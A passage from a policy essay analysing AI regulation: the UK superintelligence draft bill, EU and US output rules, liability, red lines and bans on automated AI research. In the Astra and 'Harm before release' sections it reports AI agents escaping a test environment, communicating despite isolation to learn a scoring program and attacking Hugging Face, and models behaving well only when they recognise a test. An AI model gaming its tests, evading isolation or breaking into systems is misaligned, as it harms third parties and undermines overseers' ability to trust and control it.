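In Section 3 of the UK draft, the test of serious damage to national security depends on a system's ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" four authorities, from the armed forces to the police. The section contains no measure of intelligence, so a hacking system that could disable the army's communications would be illegal even if it could do nothing else, while a brilliant AI mathematician that posed no threat to the state would be legal.

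This definition follows the danger more closely than a comparison with human ability, but its verbs cover tasks of very different difficulty. Criminals circumvent the police every day, while neutralising the British army would be far harder. It is also unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, plural words in a British statute normally include the singular, so a court might decide that defeating a single police force is enough. The definition would then have to rely on the phrase "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" to exclude less capable systems, and the draft does not define that phrase.

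Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, has described superintelligent AI as "AI that can autonomously compromise national security" (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). Section 3 has no word corresponding to "autonomously", so it could cover a tool that people direct. In November, Burnham disclosed that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack that led the government to take some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). A prosecutor could argue that such tools can render part of the government ineffective. The defence would probably win by arguing that a benefits department's website has little to do with national security, but ControlAI presumably did not want the definition of superintelligence to depend on that argument. Adding "independently",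 which the draft defines in another section, to Section 3 would solve much of the problem.

### Applying the definitions to Astra

OpenAI's Astra is a useful test case because the company has already declared it dangerous enough for its highest cybersecurity category.

Under the American wording of 3 September, a prosecutor would have a strong case that Astra is superintelligent. The summary refers to "domains or tasks", so the prosecutor could list many individual tasks, in fields such as programming, mathematics and translation, at which the model equals most people. OpenAI could point to work that AI still does badly. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's models could not make the most important contributions to AI training on their own. But a system can have a few weaknesses and still match people across a broad range. The wording of 23 September gives OpenAI a better defence, because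 the prosecutor would have to show that Astra exceeds human performance in most domains.

The takeover test is harder to meet. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face during the summer. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models compromised the infrastructure of three organisations after a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner gave the models internet access. In both incidents, models got past companies' security, which is far short of overpowering a state. Burnham told MPs that the UK's AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but the institute has not claimed that today's models could defeat the authorities.

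Astra is therefore probably not superintelligent under section 3 either, if a court reads "circumvent" strictly. If evading one authority is enough, the answer is much less certain. Nobody could settle the question with a realistic test, because an AI that actually overpowered the armed forces would have caused the disaster the law is supposed to prevent. A simulation would be safer, but it would share the weaknesses of other capability tests.

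### Why a lawyer wants earlier thresholds

Katalina Hernandez, a technology lawyer, argued in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (LessWrong, 2025) that many proposed bans would fail for a related reason. They define the prohibited system by the harm it causes. She had seen campaigners, for example, define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. A regulator has to act before harm occurs, but if extinction is what identifies the prohibited system, the rule can apply only once nobody is alive to enforce it.

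She accepted that ordinary law is full of vague terms. Society survives when a court makes the tragic mistake of confusing murder with manslaughter, but a mistake about AGI might be irreversible. She also expected an AGI ban to resemble product-safety law, with fines instead of prison, and thought companies would treat it as multinationals treat tax. Multinationals' lawyers find arrangements that satisfy the wording of the law but defeat its purpose, and the companies avoid perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to collect. An AGI ban that developers could avoid to the same extent would be useless.

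Her solution was to ban precursors, the measurable abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. She offered autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as examples, not as a formal proposal. She also wanted strict liability, which applies whatever the developer intended. European data-protection law already works somewhat like this, since a regulator can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. She warned that if safety researchers did not do this work, policymakers would fall back on whatever was easiest to measure, probably training compute.

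The argument defeats a definition that applies only after extinction has happened. It is weaker against the two bills, because both depend on what a system can do, and a system can have an ability it never uses. Mondaq's description of the UK bill as defining superintelligence "by its outcomes" misses this difference. The remaining problem is proof, because a regulator could in principle act against a system able to overthrow a government, but would struggle to show in advance that the system had that ability.

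Hernandez took nuclear treaties as her model, saying they succeeded by banning concrete precursors, but most of her figures do not come from treaty bans. The 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantities", the approximate amounts with which someone might be able to make a bomb. (The uranium figure counts only the uranium-235.) Inspectors use these quantities to plan their checks, and a country may lawfully hold far more under inspection. The missile limits, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, come from voluntary export guidelines that do not stop anyone from owning missiles. The "zero-yield" standard for nuclear tests is the negotiating countries' interpretation of a treaty ban on all nuclear explosions, but that treaty has never entered into force.

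These corrections weaken her example more than her conclusion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons without defining a nuclear weapon, and inspectors rely on precise quantities to enforce it. A broad prohibition can work alongside numerical thresholds, which is roughly how the UK draft is meant to work.

### Precursor skills in the UK draft

Section 5 of ControlAI's draft defines a "precursor skill" as an ability whose growth people could reasonably take as a sign that superintelligence is near. Ministers would have to designate four:

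- **Cyberattack:** gaining unauthorized access to computer systems.
- **Manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm. Speech protected by the European Convention on Human Rights does not count as such an action.
- **Acquiring money:** obtaining enough funds, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- **Dangerous technology:** designing, making or obtaining things such as biological weapons, or vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm.

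A system has one of these skills only if it can use that skill "independently". It acts independently if the people involved play a token part, supply resources or access, or carry out the system's instructions. A model that told a burglar which commands to type would be acting independently, even though the burglar typed them. This definition covers much behaviour that a stricter test of autonomy would miss.

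Under section 13, ministers must prescribe precautions to avoid "material" improvements in these skills. An improvement is material if a qualified expert, looking at the available evidence, would consider it a meaningful increase. Ministers may set test scores or other thresholds as evidence of this, but these would not be conclusive, so keeping a model just under a threshold would not by itself mean that a developer had complied with the law.

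Besides screening training data and withholding rewards for the four skills, developers would have to identify and manage other abilities likely to carry over into those skills.

This last requirement could affect AI development more than the other two combined. A model that was never trained on hacking manuals can still learn to hack by becoming a very good programmer, because finding mistakes in its own code takes much the same skill as finding them in someone else's. Programming is also among the most valuable things that AI companies sell. The draft leaves the meaning of "management" to regulations, which could require anything from extra tests to a limit on how good a model may become at writing software.

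Before making the regulations, ministers would have to give Parliament an assessment explaining how each precaution reduced a specific risk and why the precautions went no further than necessary. They would have to review the assessment at least every six months, and the burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. A developer that ignored the precautions without a reasonable excuse would face a fine. However, the penalty clause in ControlAI's draft mistakenly refers to section 13(7), which is about reviewing the assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence.

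### Banning the approach to superintelligence

The precursor skills also affect the main ban, because section 7 counts anything designed to materially improve one of them as an activity designed to help develop superintelligence. An individual who does this intentionally could go to prison for life, even if no system ever meets section 3.

Section 8 makes recklessness easier to prove. If someone's work materially improves a precursor skill, the court must presume a substantial risk that the work could contribute to superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the person unreasonably disregarded that risk, but failure to take the required precautions is enough to show this unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 29 lets a minister stop an activity for up to six months, with possible renewals, when a skill is reaching a dangerous level, even if the developer has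 obeyed every rule.

Staff at a British laboratory could face life sentences for deliberately building a model with Astra's hacking skills, even though section 3 probably does not cover such a model. Astra used unreported software flaws during testing, which looks like independent cyberattack ability. The laboratory might say that it wanted to help defenders repair their systems, but section 7 rules out good intentions as a defence. OpenAI would be safe if it did essentially all the work in the United States, since the draft applies only where a substantial part of the activity takes place in Britain.

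The UK draft therefore meets much of Hernandez's demand for a law that works before a catastrophe, but it is less precise than she wanted. It sets no numerical limits for the skills, and "material improvement" depends on expert judgment until ministers write the regulations. The most serious offences also require intention or recklessness, whereas she wanted strict liability.

The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since identified the same gap in British law generally. In November it listed ten weaknesses in the country's AI safeguards, beginning with "missing definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds". It wants ministers to use the AI Security Institute's evidence to decide which risks society should accept, and it wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee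 calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

### Does the wording have to be precise from the start?

Several people who replied to Hernandez on LessWrong thought she was asking too much of campaigners. One pointed out that supporters of the American assault weapons ban had simply called for a ban on "assault weapons", while the statute listed particular models, features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. A campaign for an AGI ban, they argued, could also leave the details to the drafters. Hernandez agreed that campaigns can talk about extinction, but said they need a better answer when a legislator asks what exactly to prohibit.

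Another commenter drew a less comforting lesson from the same statute, that a definition can be exact and still have little to do with the danger. In this person's view, the law banned some guns largely because they looked military and left more powerful hunting rifles on sale.

Hernandez also faced the objection that most serious proposals already use proxies, such as training compute or the number of advanced chips a person may own. She conceded that her original claim was "probably too broad" and said she had been describing the language of advocacy groups. The bills that followed a year later give her claim some support, because both include the capacity for catastrophe in the definition itself. One reply pointed out that proxies have a weakness too, since a limit on chips works only if superintelligence needs a great many of them. The same commenter said that after OpenAI announced an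 early reasoning model, university researchers took about four months to add similar abilities to an existing model for less than $5,000.

The best reply came from a commenter who proposed starting with a definition that is almost certainly too broad and narrowing it as knowledge improves, since nobody yet knows where the dangerous level lies. Waiting for exact wording would give companies time to get closer to the danger and to lobby against any limit. Hernandez agreed that governments could not wait for a perfect definition, but she worried that companies' lawyers would search every word of a loose one for a way round it. People who had worked on the EU's Code of Practice told her that successive drafts had become weaker after comments from the large AI developers, even though the code was voluntary.

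A broad first definition is easier to defend if the law provides a way to narrow it, but both bills make narrowing difficult. Under the UK draft, ministers can relax the precautions when they review them and can add new precursor skills with Parliament's approval, but they cannot remove any of the original four without a new Act. The American pause on advanced AI would end once the new department had rules and a review process in place, but the ban on superintelligence is permanent. If its definition turned out to be too broad, Congress would have to pass another law.

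## What do rules on outputs and uses catch, and what do they miss?

A court applying a rule on outputs or uses can examine what a system did or how someone used it, usually with records of the event, whereas a court applying a capability ban has to predict what a system could do. The European Union and the United States both have rules on outputs or uses in force.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a closed list of prohibited practices. The original eight have applied since February 2025. They concern AI systems that:

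- manipulate people with hidden or deceptive techniques, where this is likely to cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likely result
- score people on their behaviour or character, leading to unjustified or disproportionate treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
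- build face-recognition databases by gathering pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer people's emotions at work or in education
- use biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identify people in public places remotely and in real time for law enforcement

Some of these bans have exceptions, such as for police searches for missing people. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, added bans on AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

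For most of the original items, the Act prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but the ban on live identification covers only use. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, or starts using it itself, for its intended purpose.

A call-centre company could design software that reads its employees' moods from their voices, and train the model for it, without breaching Article 5 of the EU AI Act. It would breach the article when managers started using the software on their staff. Another article excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act, although the duties on general-purpose models apply to some of a developer's earlier work.

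The ban on face databases comes closest to a rule about development, because companies collect pictures of faces to build recognition systems. But even this ban applies only when someone supplies or uses the software that collects them.

### Forged intimate images in American law

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is a purer output rule. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic forgeries made with AI. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

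A user who forges a nude picture of a colleague commits the Act's offence by publishing it or threatening to, but not by making it and keeping it on his own computer. The Act does not regulate AI models, so a developer can train an image generator that is very good at forging such pictures without committing the offence.

Another bill, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue anyone who knowingly produces a sexually explicit forgery of them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill would cover the man who kept the picture to himself, but the developer would still have broken no rule by training the software he used.

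### Why many people prefer output rules

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's deep-learning research group, made the best-known argument for output rules while opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. He compared AI to an electric motor, which someone can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that nobody can make a motor that works in a blender but not in a bomb, so the law should regulate the bombs. Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed the bill, saying it applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a risky setting.

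The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. A phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a dangerous link, may read exactly like a bank's ordinary email. The only malicious part is the link, which the criminal can add later. Testing how well a model writes would therefore show little about whether it is dangerous, but an email provider can see thousands of identical messages leading to the same fake website.

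Violations of output rules are also easier to prove in court. A prosecutor under the TAKE IT DOWN Act needs the image, the victim's evidence and a record of who posted it. Nobody has to estimate the most a model can do or worry that it performed badly on purpose. Output rules also leave researchers free to experiment, including the doctoral student whose small models could fall under ControlAI's task list. And these rules don't become obsolete when engineers change their methods. The Act's definition of a forgery covers any technological means of making one, so it wouldn't need to be amended for a new kind of image generator.

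In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, has an advantage over regulating conduct in advance when the people running an activity know more about its risks than a regulator does. This is true of AI companies, whose staff understand the models far better than officials do. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use that knowledge, including to take precautions that no official would have thought of.

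Shavell also pointed out that liability works badly when the person who causes the harm could not pay for it or might never be sued. Suppose a laboratory is considering an experiment that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, that is the most it can lose, so the expected cost to its owners is only $100 million. They would rationally refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost.

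This calculation suggests that output rules work much better for forged pictures, fraud and unfair hiring than for catastrophes. A company can compensate the victim of a forgery, and other companies can learn from the judgment.

### Does judging AI by its effects create other problems?

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks output rules can be too strict as well as too weak. In *AI Is Not A Product*, he criticizes laws that treat AI like an ordinary product and judge it by the harm it does in each field. A model that is good at tutoring children may be good at coaching criminals for the same reasons, and a developer cannot easily remove one ability without the other. But when a crime victim sues, liability law gives the company no credit for the children its model helped. If every affected group wins its own restriction, the combined rules could prevent benefits that no group was defending.

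His objection applies mainly to strict liability. In an ordinary negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the usefulness of the activity can affect the answer. A developer that spent heavily on safeguards for its tutoring model would have a defence.

Leicht also argues that some harms come from many products together. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single product launch caused it, and a regulator who checked each phone and each app would have found little to forbid. AI companions could have a similar effect. This is a gap in output rules. Rules on capabilities or development tasks would not obviously do better, though, because the damage would depend on how millions of people use fairly harmless systems.

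Leicht is willing to accept some scams and other preventable harm in exchange for rules that concentrate on the companies and resources behind AI. Those harms are serious, and governments do not have to accept all of them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not prevent Congress from regulating AI laboratories, though Leicht is right that legislators have limited time and political support.

### Behavioural red lines

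Some researchers want output rules that apply to the AI system's own conduct. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other experts contributed to in 2025, distinguishes unacceptable uses by people from unacceptable behaviours by AI. Using AI for illegal video surveillance would be an unacceptable use. An AI assistant secretly watching a third party through a webcam would be an unacceptable behaviour, even if it did so to complete a legitimate task for a user with good intentions.

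The article's possible red lines include an AI copying itself without permission, breaking into computer systems, helping people develop weapons of mass destruction and pretending to be human. An ideal red line would be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere. The experts admit several of their examples fail this standard. For instance, whether an answer about chemistry counts as weapons advice depends on what the user already knows and wants to do.

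The Global Call for AI Red Lines brought the idea of red lines to diplomats in September 2025. More than 200 prominent signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on them by the end of 2026.

A few words can determine whether a red line is an output rule or a capability rule. The World Economic Forum article proposes that systems must not copy themselves autonomously, which is a rule about an act. It also mentions an earlier statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, under which no system should be *able* to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This is a capability rule and is far stricter. Copying files and renting a server are routine jobs for an AI programming agent, so the stricter wording could ban many useful systems that have never copied themselves.

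In practice, a rule about acts can come close to being a capability rule. Russell and his colleagues want governments to do more than wait for a violation and impose a fine. They suggest that developers might need to present a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose. They also want red lines that a developer cannot satisfy with a simple filter on the system's answers. The developer would have to show that a system able to break into computers would reliably not do so.

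This is a question about the system's tendencies, and it is hard to answer by testing because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, as the earlier discussion of OpenAI's Astra showed. A developer could give a much more convincing guarantee if its system lacked the ability. A regulator who demanded near-certainty would therefore in effect be limiting capabilities, while one who accepted weaker evidence would be relying on penalties after the event.

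### Harm before release

In July 2026, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another, but METR's investigation found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

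A rule about products would have missed the attack. Article 5 would have missed it too, because hacking is not on its list. The red line against breaking into computer systems would have covered the attack, but only if the rule applied inside laboratories as well as to products.

Ordinary criminal law fits the case poorly too. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and a prosecutor cannot charge the agents. Leicht warned that the more independently a system acts, the harder it is to hold anyone else responsible for what it does.

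An output rule depends on someone noticing the output and tracing it to its source. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Agents that hid their activity better might have delayed the discovery much longer.

Hugging Face was able to carry on after the attack, but punishment would come too late to prevent a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. Managers might even take such a risk knowingly if they believed a rival was about to overtake them, because the penalty for an accident might seem small compared with losing to that rival.

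Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, weakens output rules in another way. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. The authorities can still prosecute someone who uses it to commit fraud, but the developer can't correct or withdraw the model. If the first serious misuse shows that releasing the weights was a mistake, thousands of copies may already exist.

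### Can liability and monitoring reach inside a laboratory?

Supporters of output rules can answer much of this by pointing to negligence law, which has no exemption for research. A company whose tests damage someone else's computers can be liable, just as a chemical firm can be when its laboratory explodes, if the victim shows that the company failed to take reasonable care. Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

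In the 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to extend liability to risks that are too large for any company to pay for. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A developer whose AI system escaped and did $1 million of damage might owe far more than that if the same failure could have killed thousands of people. The developer would then pay for the risk it took while it could still afford to.

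This would correct part of the problem in Shavell's analysis, but it depends on smaller accidents happening first. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, there is no earlier case in which to award the damages. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened, which experts cannot yet do reliably.

Monitoring could produce warnings without a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, including any loss of control. Larger developers would also have to report catastrophic risks arising from their internal use of a model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to report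 it even though it happened in a test.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding by the Secretary. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

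These powers would make internal conduct much easier to control, but they go beyond an output rule. The Secretary would act on a prediction about what a model might do, and would need much the same evidence as a regulator enforcing a capability threshold. The Hugging Face attack might have triggered the reporting duty without coming close to meeting the standard for an emergency order.

### Where does development end and use begin?

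The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger proposal that would have divided power between Congress and the states according to what a rule targeted. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. States would have kept the power to regulate how people use AI but lost the power to regulate how companies build models. The restriction would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

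Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the draft would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", such as laws that require testing before release. The word "targeting" comes from the section's statement of purpose. The binding clause prohibits state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (*The Great American AI Act*, 2026, text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

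The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including setting training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Deployment means making a model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software". The draft would leave in force state laws about anything that happens upon or after deployment, as well as laws of general applicability, which do not single out AI.

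The definition of deployment leaves unclear whether internal use counts. If deployment means making a model available for use, a laboratory that gives an unreleased model to 500 of its own researchers has deployed it, and a state could regulate what the researchers do with it. But a company could argue that deployment means release to outsiders. Everything it did with the model in-house would then be development, which a state would have no power to regulate.

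Another difficulty is that companies train models repeatedly. A company may release a model, train it further on what users do and release the new version a month later, so the second round of training comes after one deployment and before another. The draft makes anyone who substantially modifies a model the developer of the modified version, which suggests that this training counts as development again. A state law about how companies learn from their customers' conversations might then be valid or void depending on which version a court considered.

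The most disputed problem concerns state laws that regulate use but affect training. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected courts to look at what a law does as well as its wording. He cited a Supreme Court case about a federal law that let only the national government regulate slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Court struck down the ban as it applied to slaughterhouses because it worked as an order to them. The Court reasoned that otherwise any state could regulate slaughterhouses by regulating the sale of meat.

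A chatbot law could raise the same issue. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer a chatbot that encourages suicide, and a developer can comply only by training the model differently. On paper the law regulates the finished service, but in practice it also regulates training. Bullock thought the draft might therefore invalidate some child-safety laws, and would almost certainly invalidate parts of a Texas law against developing systems to produce child abuse material.

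*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to his article, argues that he overlooked the word "model". A model is the trained set of numbers at the centre of a product, while most state laws govern the complete system a customer uses. Many companies build chatbots on models somebody else trained. They can obey Idaho's chatbot law, for example, by displaying warnings, filtering answers and directing suicidal users to a crisis service, without altering the model. The reply also points out that the Texas law does not let the attorney general seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed.

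The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation took nearly the opposite view in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). It argued that companies using somebody else's model cannot fix the most important faults because they have no access to its training data or weights. If a hiring system discriminates against women, the evidence may exist only in the developer's records. The group also believed that a developer can prevent a model from producing child abuse images only by training it differently and building in safety changes.

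The disagreement is about whether a company can obey a particular law without changing the model. The reply to Bullock has the better argument about Idaho's law, because most of that law's duties concern the service around the model. ARI overstates its case on images, since a company can also block forbidden requests and scan the results before showing them to anyone. But ARI's argument is much stronger once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then remove the filters, so what the model learned in training matters far more.

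Even the sponsors' reading of the draft shows how hard the line is to draw. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named parts of SB 942, California's law on marking AI-generated content, among the rules the draft would override. A watermark is part of a system's output, so many readers would have expected states to keep control over it.

State legislators expected companies to exploit the uncertainty. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter predicting that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). A state might eventually win such a case, but its law could be on hold for much of the three years.

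### What happened to the draft

Obernolte and Trahan divided most of the draft into 11 smaller bills and never introduced it as a single bill. Saxena reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The new bill largely stopped trying to separate development from use. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. Rules for users, protections for children and generally applicable laws would survive. Courts would still have to decide who counts as a developer, but they would no longer have to decide whether each state AI law affected development or use.

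Under the June draft, a state could not have adopted a named-task rule such as a ban on laboratories letting an AI design its successor's rewards, because that would specifically regulate the development of a model. The July bill would probably allow it, since a ban on a research task is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports.

Trahan has since proposed to weaken the federal restriction further. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of the month. Politico reported that the revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues,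 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without him, since Democrats won control of both chambers in November and the new Congress meets in January.

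## What would a ban on named development tasks prohibit?

Trahan's revised bill would reportedly make companies disclose recursive self-improvement, while ControlAI's draft for the United Kingdom would make much of the work leading to it a crime. Under section 14 of the draft, a person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities that fall within the description of an "ASI precursor accelerant".

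Section 6 defines an accelerant as a technological or scientific objective that, on a reasonable view, would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible if achieved. A minister must also have listed the objective in regulations. The draft requires the minister to list "automated AI research and development", meaning the objective of enabling AI systems with "material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent".

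ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* has gaps. It sets no deadline for the regulations that section 14 needs before it can prohibit anything. The offence also concerns activities, whereas an accelerant is an objective. A company that builds a research agent for its customers clearly has the objective of enabling automated research, even if it never runs the agent. A customer who uses the agent to improve a model is a slightly harder case, but a court would probably apply the ban, because the tasks listed in section 6 describe research rather than toolmaking.

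### The six groups of tasks

In each example below, assume that the AI works without a person's prior approval.

| Tasks in section 6 | Laboratory example |
|---|---|
| Generating, choosing or refining hypotheses, architectures, training methods, tests or experimental designs | An agent reads a month of failed experiments, decides that the network is forgetting early parts of long documents, and designs four alternatives |
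| Designing, building, training, testing, optimising or validating AI systems or their components | An agent writes the code for a small translation model, trains it, finds a bug and trains it again |
| Acquiring, generating or synthesising data or training signals to improve AI systems | A model writes 200,000 maths problems with worked answers and discards the poor ones, and the next model trains on the rest |
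| Designing, implementing or modifying feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms | A model that grades another model's honesty rewrites its own marking guide when the scores stop rising |
| Managing, coordinating or carrying out whole research or engineering workflows | Over a weekend, one agent divides a project among thirty others, books computing time and cancels the experiments that are going badly |
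| Designing, verifying, optimising, making, packaging or testing specialised AI hardware | An agent rearranges the circuits of a chip for training neural networks until signals cross it faster |

The groups overlap. Most of a machine-learning engineer's work is designing, building, training and testing AI systems, so a prosecutor would rarely need the other five groups. Listing data and rewards separately still helps, because the people who work on them may not think of themselves as designing an AI system.

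The list is also broad because Section 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes probably meets this definition, so the ban applies to research on spam filters as well as on the most advanced models.

The hardware group extends the ban to chip companies. Google has used a reinforcement-learning system called AlphaChip to lay out parts of several generations of its AI chips. Whether this would remain legal depends on how much Google's engineers decide in advance.

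### When does an AI act with "material autonomy"?

These tasks are offences only if they meet both parts of the test described earlier: the AI determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage of direction or design".

If a researcher asks a model for ideas and uses one of them, the model has influenced the design, so most disputes would be about approval. The table applies the test to five arrangements.

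| Arrangement | What a person decided beforehand | Material autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer has a model write code for a training method she chose | The goal and the method | No |
| A model proposes ten experiments and a researcher picks three before any begin | The three experiments | No |
| A model grades answers using principles that staff wrote | The principles and the grading method | Probably not |
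| A model devises and runs experiments overnight to reduce errors | Only the goal | Probably |
| A tuning program tries settings within ranges an engineer chose | The ranges, but not the settings | Unclear |

The overnight case depends on what counts as a "material stage", which the draft does not define. If a night's work is one stage, the researcher could approve a detailed plan in the evening and go home. If every new design begins a stage, an agent that devises 40 experiments needs 40 approvals. At ten minutes each, reading the designs would take nearly seven hours, and the laboratory would lose much of the speed it wanted from the agent. Supporters of the bill might welcome that, since they want to slow automated research.

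The tuning program is an awkward case because engineers have used such programs for many years. These programs search for good values of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step. The engineer never sees most of the values tried. She has arguably specified the method in advance, and it is doubtful whether such a simple program is an AI system, but the draft does not settle either point.

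The draft also doesn't specify how careful the approval must be. Under Section 5, on precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" doesn't count. Section 6 has no equivalent, so the work might remain lawful even if a researcher clicks "approve" without reading. A court could decide that only genuine approval counts, but the defence would argue that the drafter included that requirement in Section 5 and left it out of Section 6.

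Finally, the objective must be for autonomous AI to do the research "to a substantial extent". Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August, according to the company's own index. That sounds substantial, but it is unclear whether a court should measure the AI's share of the whole company's work, of one project or of one task. An agent that did all of a tiny project would meet the test if the court considered only that project, but not if it considered the whole company's work.

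### Offences and penalties

To convict someone under section 14, a prosecutor would have to show that the person engaged in the activities intentionally, but not that the work succeeded or that the person wanted to build a superintelligence.

Section 18 applies the same penalties as for developing superintelligence itself, which are set out in section 17. An individual can go to prison for life, and a company can face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of £10 billion a year could be fined up to £1 billion plus about £1.4 million a day.

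Prosecutors could also use section 7, the main ban, because it treats work on an accelerant as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence. The two offences overlap almost completely for deliberate acts. Section 7 also covers recklessness, but the presumption of substantial risk in cases about precursor skills does not extend to accelerants, so prosecutors would have to prove that the automated research created such a risk.

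Section 22 extends responsibility beyond the head of the laboratory. Anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or takes part in the work, counts as having committed it too. To avoid liability, an individual must show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who noticed that colleagues had stopped checking the agent's designs, and carried on, could not use this defence. When sentencing someone under the main ban, judges must consider the offender's seniority and any precautions the offender took, and they would presumably do the same under section 14.

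A conviction under the main ban also leads to forfeiture, and normally destruction, of models, data, code and hardware. Forfeiture is less certain after a conviction for automated research, because the clause covers items used in or produced by the development of a superintelligent system, and a company could argue that it never had one. If that argument succeeded, the company might keep the model that its agents had unlawfully improved.

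### How the list can grow

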